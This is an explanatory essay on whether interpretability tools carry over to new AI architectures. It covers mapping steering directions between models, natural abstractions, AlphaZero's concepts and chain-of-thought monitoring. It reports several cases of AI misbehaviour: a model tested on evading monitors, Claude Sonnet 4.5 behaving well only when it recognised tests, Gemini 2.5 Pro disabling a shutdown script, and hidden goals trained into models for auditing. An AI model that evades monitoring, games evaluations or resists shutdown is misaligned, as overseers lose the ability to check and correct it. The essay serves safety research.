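A two-dimensional example shows why the map fitted on school mathematics failed. Suppose a source model has two activations. The first varies with the subject of a prompt, and the second with how harmful the request is. Mathematics problems vary in subject, but none is harmful, so the second activation never changes.

The regression can learn how the first activation relates to the target model, but it has no data about the second. It sets the second activation's weights to zero, because any other value would add to the penalty without reducing the error. A refusal direction of (0, 1) lies entirely along the second axis, so the map would turn it into a vector of zeros.

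Most directions are partly covered. If the two activations vary independently, the regression keeps a fraction *s*/(*s* + λ) of a direction's component along each axis, where *s* measures how much the data vary along that axis. The coverage score, *c*, is the length of the kept part divided by the direction's original length.

Let λ be 1, and let *s* be 99 for the first axis and 0 for the second. The fractions are then 0.99 and 0. A tool pointing along (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.594, 0), so *c* is 0.594. The result lies entirely along the subject axis, so steering with it would push the target towards a different subject. If a few harmful requests raise *s* on the second axis to 9, that axis's fraction becomes 0.9, the mapped tool becomes (0.594, 0.72), and *c* rises to 0.93.

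Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models are related linearly wherever the map has data, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²).

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the pair of models. The general map's average coverage for refusal was 0.88, so even in the best case, where κ is 1, the error could be as large as 28 degrees. Adding relevant prompts raised coverage to 0.995, which lowers that limit to about 6 degrees.

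The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The ARC results also show that data on the right topic is not enough for a map. The general prompts already included 600 ARC questions, but without answers, and the correctness tool reads a question followed by a possible answer.

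The coverage score has limits as a warning. Its values aren't comparable across tools. Under the general map, average coverage of 0.64 went with 77% recovery on TruthfulQA, but 0.58 went with only 16% on ARC. More importantly, researchers calculate the score almost entirely from the source model, so it can be close to 1 even if the target has no matching concept. The proof assumes a linear relationship between the two models. That assumption seems to hold reasonably well for these 11 models, but a high score is no evidence that it would hold for a very different one.

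### Why earlier studies disagreed

Gaps in the data used to fit the map between models may explain some earlier failures. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that make a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write in a particular language and transferred them to a 2-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's own direction for Bulgarian succeeded 31% of the time, and the transferred one 1%. For Czech, the figures were 42% and 2%. Directions for languages more common in ordinary training text transferred better. This would be expected if the map was fitted on too little Bulgarian and Czech, though the two models may also represent rare languages less consistently.

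Armstrong and colleagues describe three other studies of steering between models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) carried directions between models of up to 3 billion parameters, using maps that were trained on data from each task and would therefore have had good coverage. Agarwal (2026) reported that most concepts transferred between models above about 1.7 billion parameters, with worse results below that size. The two smallest target models in the 11-model study recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect, so small size alone doesn't prevent transfer, at least for refusal.

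The most serious challenge comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four models from different families on insecure code, a kind of training that can cause misbehaviour well beyond programming. Within each model, one direction separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy, and subtracting it reduced "code spillover", presumably code in answers that didn't call for it, by 21–51 percentage points. Syed then used ridge regression to map a direction from one model to another. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the mapped direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. The change was therefore not evidence that the models shared a direction for misalignment.

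Poor coverage could explain this result, but the choice of behaviour may matter too. Many kinds of interference can disrupt an unwanted behaviour, so a random direction might reduce it simply by disturbing the model, but it is much less likely to produce a polite refusal to name three jobs. If Syed tested the carried directions by trying to reduce misbehaviour, the test would have been less able to distinguish real transfer from general disruption, and without the random controls the result would have looked like a success.

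### What the translation still needs

All 11 models in Armstrong and colleagues' study are transformer language models. The study therefore supports transfer between models of different sizes and families, but doesn't test transfer to another architecture or to an agent trained by trial and error. Armstrong and colleagues also tested only single directions, not circuits or the features that sparse autoencoders find, and they think these may need a different kind of map.

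The method could be tried on a transformer and a state-space model trained on the same text, such as Pythia and Mamba. Many of their features fire on the same inputs, and both have a residual stream, so the regression wouldn't need to be redesigned. If a tool transferred as well between these models as between two transformers, that would be much better evidence that architecture matters little.

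Researchers also need access to the target model's activations, which companies usually don't give to outside users. And they need to fit the map on prompts that produce, in both models, the activations the tool reads or changes. Such prompts are easy to find for refusal or film reviews. They would be much harder to find for a tool meant to detect a plan that the new system has never been seen to form, because nobody would know which prompts lead the system to form it.

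## Would a more capable agent still use concepts that humans recognise?

Translating a tool from one model to another works only if the second model has a matching concept. The 11 language models in Armstrong and colleagues' study all learned from human writing, so it isn't surprising that they shared concepts such as refusing a request or liking a film. A more capable agent might learn from its own experiments and sensors while pursuing goals that no person has. Whether people could still understand it depends on the last three of the six premises: that people can recognise the concepts a method recovers, that these concepts cover all the important cognition, and that all this stays true as the system changes.

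### Colour cameras and a pixel game

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost always because the systems themselves are alike. Suppose two AI systems explore the same world with the same goals, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first may form a concept of blue, but the second won't. Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to dismiss this example because the difference comes from the cameras, and to make similar exceptions for differences in surroundings, computing power and goals. With these exceptions, the hypothesis would amount to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

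His example about goals is a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. An agent moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the square it is on. With plenty of memory, it could store a separate rule for each square and colour, or 72 rules. An agent that needs a short program can manage with four rules if it has suitable concepts. Those concepts are "top half" and "bottom half" if it scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, or "border" and "centre" if it scores points for a white border and a black centre. Two agents with the same senses, surroundings and memory but different goals would therefore form different concepts.

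In the comments on Harwood's essay, Wentworth agreed that systems need mostly the same environment to converge, but denied that they need similar senses. The more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also denied that the systems need similar goals, as long as their goals reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire them. A weak or narrow agent may use only some of the natural abstractions in its environment, whereas a fully general one needs nearly all of them.

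The grid game doesn't reward general-purpose abilities. If each square's starting colour is random, the game also has no natural latent to find, because no part of the grid carries information about any other. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring. The game is therefore a poor test of whether capable minds converge on the same concepts, but it does show that an agent's most useful concepts need not be natural abstractions.

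Another reader pointed out that if both agents played on the same grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. People and AI systems that share a world would have a similar reason to learn each other's concepts, though this could take a long time. Harwood mentions the dance honeybees use to tell one another where to find nectar. People understand it only because researchers spent years studying it. The dance is good evidence that people can learn the concepts of a very different creature, but not that they would share those concepts without trying.

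### Human instruments and human scales

A broader objection is that people shape the data AI systems learn from. Most photographs show objects of the sizes people deal with, in places people visit. Satellite images and medical scans go beyond human senses, but people designed the instruments using human theories and decided where to point them. Some critics conclude that current systems are converging on the human-scale world as our instruments record it, and that combining all the available data would not change this. If so, even strong support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would be weak evidence of which concepts an agent would use if it built its own instruments.

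One argument is that chaos limits every physical observer, so even a superintelligence would have to describe a gas by the same few conserved quantities. This argument is strong for observers who care about similar timescales. But the details of a gas take a few nanoseconds to become unpredictable, and an agent that could measure and act within that time might find the speeds of individual molecules useful, and so want a different summary of the same physics.

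Another reply is that enough data outweighs differences in what observers believed at the start. Suppose two observers estimate how often a coin lands heads. One begins with no opinion. The other believes the coin is fair, with the confidence it would have after seeing 50 heads and 50 tails. After seven heads in ten flips, the first puts the chance of heads at 67% and the second at 52%. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips, their estimates are 70.0% and 69.8%.

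This makes it likely that capable observers of the same data will agree in their predictions. They may still use different concepts, because data can't distinguish between two descriptions that make identical predictions. The objection about instruments also remains, since observers with different instruments receive different data.

### Love, dogs and physics

A reader of Wentworth's 2025 plan objected that some concepts depend on the design of the mind that uses them. Love and humour may be natural concepts for people but much less so for an AI.

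An AI that has to predict people will probably need some concept of love, because love affects what they do. But people decide whether an unfamiliar case counts as love partly by consulting their own feelings, and an AI without such feelings might classify those cases differently. This would matter most to developers who wanted to use the AI's concept to specify its goals. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are. An AI may therefore share people's concept of a tree even if it does not share their reasons for protecting trees.

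Some physical concepts may be more likely than others to stay recognisable. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on interpretability and alignment, predicts that concepts of everyday objects will stay recognisable once an AI has learned them, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. But people keep replacing theoretical concepts with better ones. We still use the ancient Greeks' concept of a dog, for example, but have replaced their fundamental physics. The essay also predicts that an AI that surpasses us will replace our physics and invent specialised concepts for subjects that people have never thought about.

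Researchers may have trouble picking out the concept they want even if an AI has it. Charlie Steiner has argued that one problem with natural abstractions is that there are too many of them. For example, an AI that models people might have separate concepts for what they want, what they say they want, and what they would want if they knew more. A researcher looking for "human values" could easily choose the wrong one.

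In *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, DragonGod (2022) replied that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the algorithms that can learn efficiently about our universe favour it. Researchers could use this to rank candidate concepts, but the one they want might not come first. For example, an AI trained on text has much more direct evidence of what people say they want than of what they actually want.

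### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

Chess provides some direct evidence about the concepts of a system stronger than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and researchers found human-like chess concepts in its network. Shared training data can't explain those concepts, though the shared rules of the game probably explain some of them.

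Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. AlphaZero uses a search procedure to explore possible continuations of a game, and a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. The researchers assumed that when it prefers one continuation to another, the reason is often a concept that the network represents as a direction. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activations *t* moves into the preferred continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ its activations *t* moves into a rejected one. They searched for a vector *v* with few non-zero entries such that

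*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

At every step, the concept is then at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They compared each preferred continuation with several rejected ones, which left fewer vectors that fitted by chance. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves.

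They then checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves from the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, it learned faster from these positions than from random ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

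A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if it was easier to reconstruct from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

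Four grandmasters took part in the final test, three of them rated above 2700. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
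| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. There was also no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style as well as, or instead of, the particular concepts.

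One of the concepts combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one line, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a better position, which goes against a basic principle of human chess. A grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans before studying this concept and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one, and the researchers concluded that the grandmaster had probably not learned the concept.

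The unfamiliar concepts were built from familiar ones. Schut and colleagues found that the first was strongly related to space and recapture, two concepts that chess players already use. They suggest AlphaZero differs from people in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. AlphaZero doesn't seem to be bound by the rules of thumb that human players learn, such as bringing the king to safety early.

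The experiment supports a modest version of the recognition premise, that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman system discovers for itself. It doesn't measure what share they could learn, because the researchers selected teachable concepts. The concepts they rejected were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position. Chess may also be an easy case, because people invented the rules and can see the whole board, and the students were among the best players in the world.

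### Does anything useful lie outside natural abstractions?

Even if people could learn every concept a method recovered, the method might still miss part of the system's reasoning. Wentworth's argument that it would miss nothing important relies on his claim that a system gains nothing by using abstractions other than natural ones. In his exchange with Harwood, he said that reasoning about low-level details is correct but takes a lot of computation, while using concepts that don't match the world leads to mistakes. He argued that nearly all highly capable systems should use natural abstractions, because reasoning correctly with little computation requires them.

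Both exceptions could matter for safety. Nobody has an intuitive explanation of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, but a detailed simulation of its molecules can calculate its freezing point. An AI that designed a new material in this way could predict that the material would work without having any concept that explained why. People could still check what it was simulating and for what purpose, but they couldn't follow the reasons for the result. Wentworth expects low-level reasoning to require far too much computation in general, sometimes an exponential amount. However, if it were feasible for even one important problem, there would be a gap in what interpretability can cover.

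The other exception is that natural abstractions may not explain a system's mistakes, even if they account for everything it gets right. A system may act on a concept that fits the world badly, and that concept may be just what researchers need to discover.

Image classifiers provide a possible counterexample to Wentworth's claim. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images in which the only useful clues were patterns that mean nothing to people. The classifiers still performed well on ordinary images, and the same training images worked for networks with other architectures. A defender of the claim could say that these patterns were quirks of a collection of photographs, and that a system that also had to pick up the objects would rely on something else. That seems plausible, but a method that reported only recognisable features would have missed what these classifiers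 were using.

Wentworth has said that one of the clearest refutations of his view would be if systems with general-purpose abilities, in the same environment, failed to converge on the same abstractions because they had different goals or constraints. He also predicts that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so finding that agents used a continuous range of them would count against him. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's gear example, a continuous range would mean that each agent tracked its own mixture of speed and temperature.

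Researchers could test the hypothesis that capable agents converge on similar concepts by training agents with different goals in one rich simulated world. They would have to decide in advance how well an agent must perform on unfamiliar tasks to count as capable. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could explain any failure to converge by saying the agents weren't capable enough. If two agents met that standard and neither had the other's main concepts, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

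A more direct test of coverage is to keep only the structures that a method recognises, remove everything else, and measure how much ability the system loses. Current methods do badly on this test, including the large sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 that Sharkey and colleagues describe. Wentworth could still be right, because the removed structures might be natural abstractions that the autoencoder failed to find. A good result wouldn't be conclusive either. If a system used unrecognised structures on only one task in 10,000, removing them would lower its average success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if that task was the dangerous one.

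### When an agent revises its concepts

A system that passes all these tests today may later use different concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes adding a fact to an agent's ontology, such as that a particular dog exists, from changing the ontology itself, such as by concluding that there is no such thing as a dog. A safety rule specified in terms of human beings could stop working or have bizarre effects if the agent later reorganises its concepts so that "human being" no longer refers to anything. The essay considers "locking" an agent's ontology to prevent this, but an agent that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn very much.

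Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to expect that a more capable agent would keep human concepts, since natural latents in an old theory survive in a new one if the two theories make the same predictions. The theorem doesn't apply where the predictions differ, as they do for Newton's concept of mass at high speeds. In Newton's theory, momentum is mass times velocity, which according to relativity is 0.5% too low at a tenth of the speed of light and 56% too low at nine-tenths. A physicist who learns relativity can therefore keep using Newton's formula for cars and planets, but not for particles in an accelerator.

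An interpretability method built on human concepts might work where the agent's predictions agree with ours but become unreliable where the agent's predictions are better. Those are the cases where people would most need help understanding the agent.

Agents may also change in design. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a research proposal, questions whether the structures that researchers find inside AI systems will remain stable as capabilities grow, and whether they are a reliable basis for claims about safety. The proposal uses "substrate" for the lower-level details of a system, from its hardware to its architecture. Developers might add new components to an existing model or replace its architecture. AI systems might help design their successors, or a system might rewrite itself without human approval. In the worst case, researchers would have to start from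 scratch on a system already more capable than those in use.

The proposal presents these as plausible scenarios, not experimental results, and it acknowledges some contrary evidence, since existing interpretability techniques seem to have worked well on Mamba once adapted. It suggests that they may work less well on other architectures, especially any designed by AI systems.

An agent that redesigned itself might have a reason to preserve some of its concepts. If its goals refer to people or to paperclips, its successor needs to be able to identify them, or it could pursue something else. The agent would have no such reason to keep the concepts in the same place or format. A finding about which concepts the agent has could therefore still hold after a redesign that made every existing interpretability tool useless.

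### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI models can read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This does not require an abstraction-discovery algorithm, because the text is already in human language. But the method depends on the model's important reasoning appearing in the text, as it does in current models.

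That property was never guaranteed. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline appeared across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

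The results show that Astra's written reasoning is a less dependable guide to what it is doing. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The results therefore don't show that Astra behaves worse in ordinary use, or that it thinks in concepts people couldn't recognise.

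The role of architecture is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing anything. The safety experts it cites didn't necessarily blame this design for making Astra harder to monitor. They were more worried that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning may therefore have become less useful for reasons largely unrelated to the new design.

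OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. Methods that examine activations are an obvious candidate because they don't require the model to write down its reasoning. But current methods depend on other properties of today's models, such as the tendency to represent concepts as directions in activation space, and no theorem guarantees that future models will keep those properties either.

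## Is it worth developing architecture-independent methods now?

Whether an abstraction-discovery algorithm could work on any mind is a separate question from whether researchers should try to build one now. Researchers could still finish the theory too late even if all six premises are true, and the work could produce methods that generalise further than today's even if some are false.

### The case for starting early

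The main argument for starting now is that researchers can't rebuild a method for a new architecture until they have access to that architecture. If rebuilding takes a year and developers deploy a powerful system of the new kind after six months, nobody can inspect it properly for the next six months, however large the research budget is. A general method might take more work in total, but researchers could do that work beforehand. The delay would matter most if AI systems were helping to design their successors, because new designs might then follow one another quickly.

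So far, adapting existing methods to new architectures has often taken little effort, as when researchers applied transformer methods to Mamba. But Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT-B2 without warning, so researchers may not notice when a method needs rebuilding.

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis describes two ways to choose the wrong starting point. Researchers who start from something too abstract won't reach a practical implementation in time, and he thinks this is true of some mathematical work on idealised agents. Those who start from something too concrete, such as today's language models, won't generalise their results to superintelligence in time. He expects most research programmes to succeed if taken far enough, so he looks for the starting point that needs the fewest steps. This framing is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice, because most researchers disagree about where that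 point is, as Ruthenis acknowledges.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth justifies working on abstraction by arguing that many alignment plans get stuck on the same obstacles. He thinks understanding abstraction is one of them, and work on a shared obstacle stays useful even if any one plan fails.

He also worries that findings can lose their relevance even if the architecture stays the same. In a discussion of *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he gave the example of moving from an ordinary language model to a much bigger reasoning model, which in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. A finding about how the first model handles words might still be true of the second, but the words would have a very different relationship to what the system does in the world. This is a good reason to doubt that work on current models will last, but a weaker reason to want architecture-independent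 methods, because a method could still work after a change of architecture and yet produce findings that no longer matter.

### The missing experiments

Wentworth announced his project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis in April 2021, and both then and later that year he was optimistic about running experiments soon. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that no major test had followed, although Wentworth considers the hypothesis mostly an empirical claim. They accepted that some experiments need theory first. But they thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks learn similar features, and they weren't sure that Wentworth's programme was much closer to a major test than it had been two years earlier.

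Wentworth replied that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, not to build a defensible case for other people. He had run some simple checks on small networks that process handwritten digits. He said the details he was still working out made it hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. That is a fair defence of a young theory, since a badly chosen test can mislead, but it becomes less convincing each year the theory goes untested.

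Wentworth and Lorell tried to get feedback by building a product. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* (2023), a published conversation, they said they hoped to learn more from building products than from other people's comments on their technical work. They then spent three to four months on an image editor. They tried to edit natural latents inside a standard image-generating network so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. At every step they chose the easiest and crudest option, hoping that it would work or that they would learn from the failure. It worked badly, and they learned little. *The Plan − 2024 Update* calls the project "a pretty major mistake".

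They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Ideally, this would have led to a simulator that could work out which summary quantities to track at each scale, which people now do by hand. The project had produced nothing notable when Wentworth wrote the update.

These failures are weak evidence against the hypothesis. The editor could have failed because human concepts aren't natural latents, because the network stores them in a form the editor couldn't find, or because of the shortcuts. The failures are better evidence that architecture-independent methods would be hard to develop, since even a rough tool for one kind of network proved hard to derive from the theory.

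Wentworth's preference for image networks has also been controversial. He thinks the field's focus on language models is a mistake, because he wants to know how networks represent patterns in the physical world. A physical dog has a fairly simple relationship to patterns in pixels and a complicated one to patterns in how people use the word "dog". Some readers objected that images are messy, that text is closer to the concepts people think with, and that the general laws of how networks learn should be much the same for both. Wentworth answered that the step from raw data to concepts is one of the main things he wants to understand, and that people have already taken that step in text.

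Images seem better than text for testing whether the world itself determines which abstractions a network learns, because text passes on human categories directly. But to be useful for a language model, the results would also have to transfer to a different kind of data.

### "Much more wide open"

By 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had moved their main focus from natural latents to finding the next step, though they say in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that they don't yet know what it will look like. Natural latents might identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the one relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but they don't supply the law. The most important question for interpretability, how networks represent abstractions, is "much more wide open" than which abstractions exist in the world.

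They expect singular learning theory, or something like it, to be part of the answer. One reader objected that its basic version describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas real training makes small local changes. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing useful until all are in place. Training can then find it only by luck, which takes roughly *e*^(1000*c*) steps for some constant *c*. If the network can learn the parts in useful chunks of 50, each chunk takes only about *e*^(50*c*) steps. With *c* = 0.1, finding all the parts at once takes about 3 × 10⁴³ steps, while learning them in twenty chunks takes about 3,000.

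The reader had not worked this out rigorously or tested it. If it is right, a general theory has to cover how training proceeds as well as the solution it reaches. Two architectures might learn different abstractions from the same environment because different chunks are easy for each to learn, even if the same solution would be best for both.

Other readers thought the approach tried to reach a general theory too soon. One compared Wentworth and Lorell to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to general principles. This reader felt natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the category of trees. Another thought looking for the formula for good concepts was like looking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Wentworth and Lorell could answer part of this criticism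 by calculating how closely a range of ordinary concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. If individual objects and categories both came close to satisfying these conditions, grouping them would be a strength of the theory.

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper relies on other people's experiments for evidence that minds converge. It reports that networks contain many structures people can recognise, that researchers have successfully grafted and merged parts of different networks, and that Huh and colleagues found signs of a common representation. Later studies have weakened the evidence for a common representation.

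### Tests and tools from 2026

Wentworth and Lorell do not appear to have published a test or tool of their own in 2026, but other researchers have worked on closely related problems. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how abstract representations form in a simplified network, then checks the predictions on small convolutional networks that learned to classify shapes and colours. The representations became more abstract from layer to layer, and deeper networks ended up with more abstract ones. Larger starting weights made them less abstract. The mind-first work is looking for laws of this kind. The results also suggest that such laws will depend on the network's design and starting weights as well as the environment, so a law may apply to many architectures but give different answers for each.

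*The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a network that predicts the next image of a car on a hill. The network's representations of the car's position lie along a curve, with neighbouring positions at neighbouring points. Goodfire tests this interpretation by moving the representation along the curve and checking where the car appears in the predicted image. This is close to what Wentworth wants, but the researchers already knew to look for position.

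Tools that don't need to know this in advance are at an earlier stage. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* tests its method on a small network that learned a task about divisibility. The recovered factors had average correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.32 with three concepts the network might have been using, compared with at most 0.14 for the controls. The lower scores are hard to interpret, because the network may have solved the problem in a way the researchers hadn't thought of. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) translates the activations of a video model, V-JEPA 2, into discrete symbols that researchers can analyse with standard statistical tests. This should work on any model whose internal representations are continuous and have enough geometric structure, but the paper has shown that structure only in V-JEPA 2.

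### The pragmatic position

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in the opposite direction from Wentworth. Its *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains why the team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

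Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than simple steering. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) to argue that interpretability needs objective tasks.

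The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. It now thinks it should have tested their usefulness sooner. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Theorists of abstraction could make a similar mistake by continuing to improve a theorem's error bounds without checking whether it describes real networks.

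The DeepMind team acknowledges that advanced AI may differ greatly from language models, but expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current ones if they arrive soon. It also thinks that studying whatever is at the frontier lets researchers adapt as AI changes. It accepts that people who expect a very different design may reasonably prefer basic science. However, it thinks that they too will find it hard to know what will transfer, and should favour topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The team also values methods more than findings, since most facts about a current model won't be directly useful for a future one.

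But simple methods can stop working too. In one of the team's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought, concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by telling it that shutdown took priority. They investigated no further because the simplest method had worked. GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability suggests that reading the chain of thought may not remain an option.

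Critics of the pragmatic approach think it gives up too much. One commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them, and complained that much of the field no longer aims to fully solve misalignment. Another commenter disagreed, replying that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favours work that scores well over work that produces understanding.

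How much understanding is enough depends on what a method misses. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as researchers combine interpretability with other techniques. Suppose a dangerous plan uses one concept five times. If the method can detect that concept and its misses are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the concept is among the other 10%, the method never finds it. Almost all the risk therefore comes from concepts the method can't detect at all, and a new architecture could increase their number without anyone noticing.

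The pragmatists already have a kind of test that could measure this. In an earlier study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged others to find it. The pragmatists could train the same goal into a transformer and a state-space model, let investigators develop their method on the transformer alone, and see how often that method also finds the goal in the state-space model. Success would give the theorists some of the feedback they have lacked, though it would not show that the method works on every agent.

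### What the alternatives cost

| Approach | Main cost | What it assumes about future designs |
|---|---|---|
| A general theory of abstraction | Years of mathematics that may not lead to a usable tool | Training leaves abstractions in a form the theory can describe |
| Translating tools through maps | Suitable prompts and access to activations for each model | The new model has the same concept, in a related form |
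| Repeating the work | New research after each major change | Researchers have enough time before deployment |
| Networks designed to be interpretable | Research, and possibly weaker performance | Developers adopt the design |
| AI systems that adapt the methods | Computation and human checking | People can tell when the result is wrong |

Translation takes the least effort when it works, since a few relevant prompts can be enough, as they were for refusal directions. But it can't provide a tool for a concept that the old model lacked.

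Repeating the work assumes the least about what minds have in common, and it makes the most sense if convergence is real but unreliable. The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a less ambitious alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis, compares shared abstractions to the similar body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. Such similarities can be common and useful, yet disappear when the architecture or training changes. If this is right, researchers should expect many findings to carry over but recheck them after every major change.

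Researchers who design a network to be interpretable don't have to search for its concepts afterwards. In *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, researchers anchored the concept "red" during training, and related colours clustered near it even though the guidance was weak. However, colour is a simple domain, and researchers can only anchor concepts they have thought of in advance. The network might also keep a second version of an anchored concept elsewhere.

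Ruthenis's readable world-model is a more ambitious version of this approach. He optimistically expects it to take three to five years, and thinks it would definitely be realistic within ten. His own work would cost about $40,000 a year, though he could use $1 million a year to hire ten mathematicians and engineers. Of the three main problems, he considers the theory well developed only for the first, learning an abstraction from many examples of it. The second is recognising the same abstraction in different data, as when an object moves across the field of view. The third, which he has barely begun, is sorting raw data into suitable sets of examples. These problems depend on each other, because learning an abstraction requires examples, and finding examples requires already knowing which abstractions to look for. His time estimate therefore seems very uncertain.

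Wentworth and Ruthenis disagree about how much AI systems could speed up this work. Ruthenis expects that once he has fully formalised his problem, AI systems with superhuman mathematical ability could cut years of research to almost nothing, though he doesn't rely on this. Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the main limit, because people have to distinguish real progress from plausible nonsense. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check in the same way whether its definitions capture what people mean by an abstraction. Adapting an existing tool is easier to verify, because researchers can hide a known goal in a network with the new architecture and see whether the tool finds it.

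The best choice also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In late 2024, Wentworth thought it was most likely about ten years and one major design change away. That would leave time to develop theory, and the design change would make the theory useful. If reasoning models turned out to be enough, he expected advanced AI in only two or three years, and in that case the DeepMind team's approach looks better. Neither strategy is well suited to a new design arriving within a few years. Researchers could prepare for that case now by building collections of networks with known hidden goals in several architectures, so that they could quickly test any method they adapted to the new design.
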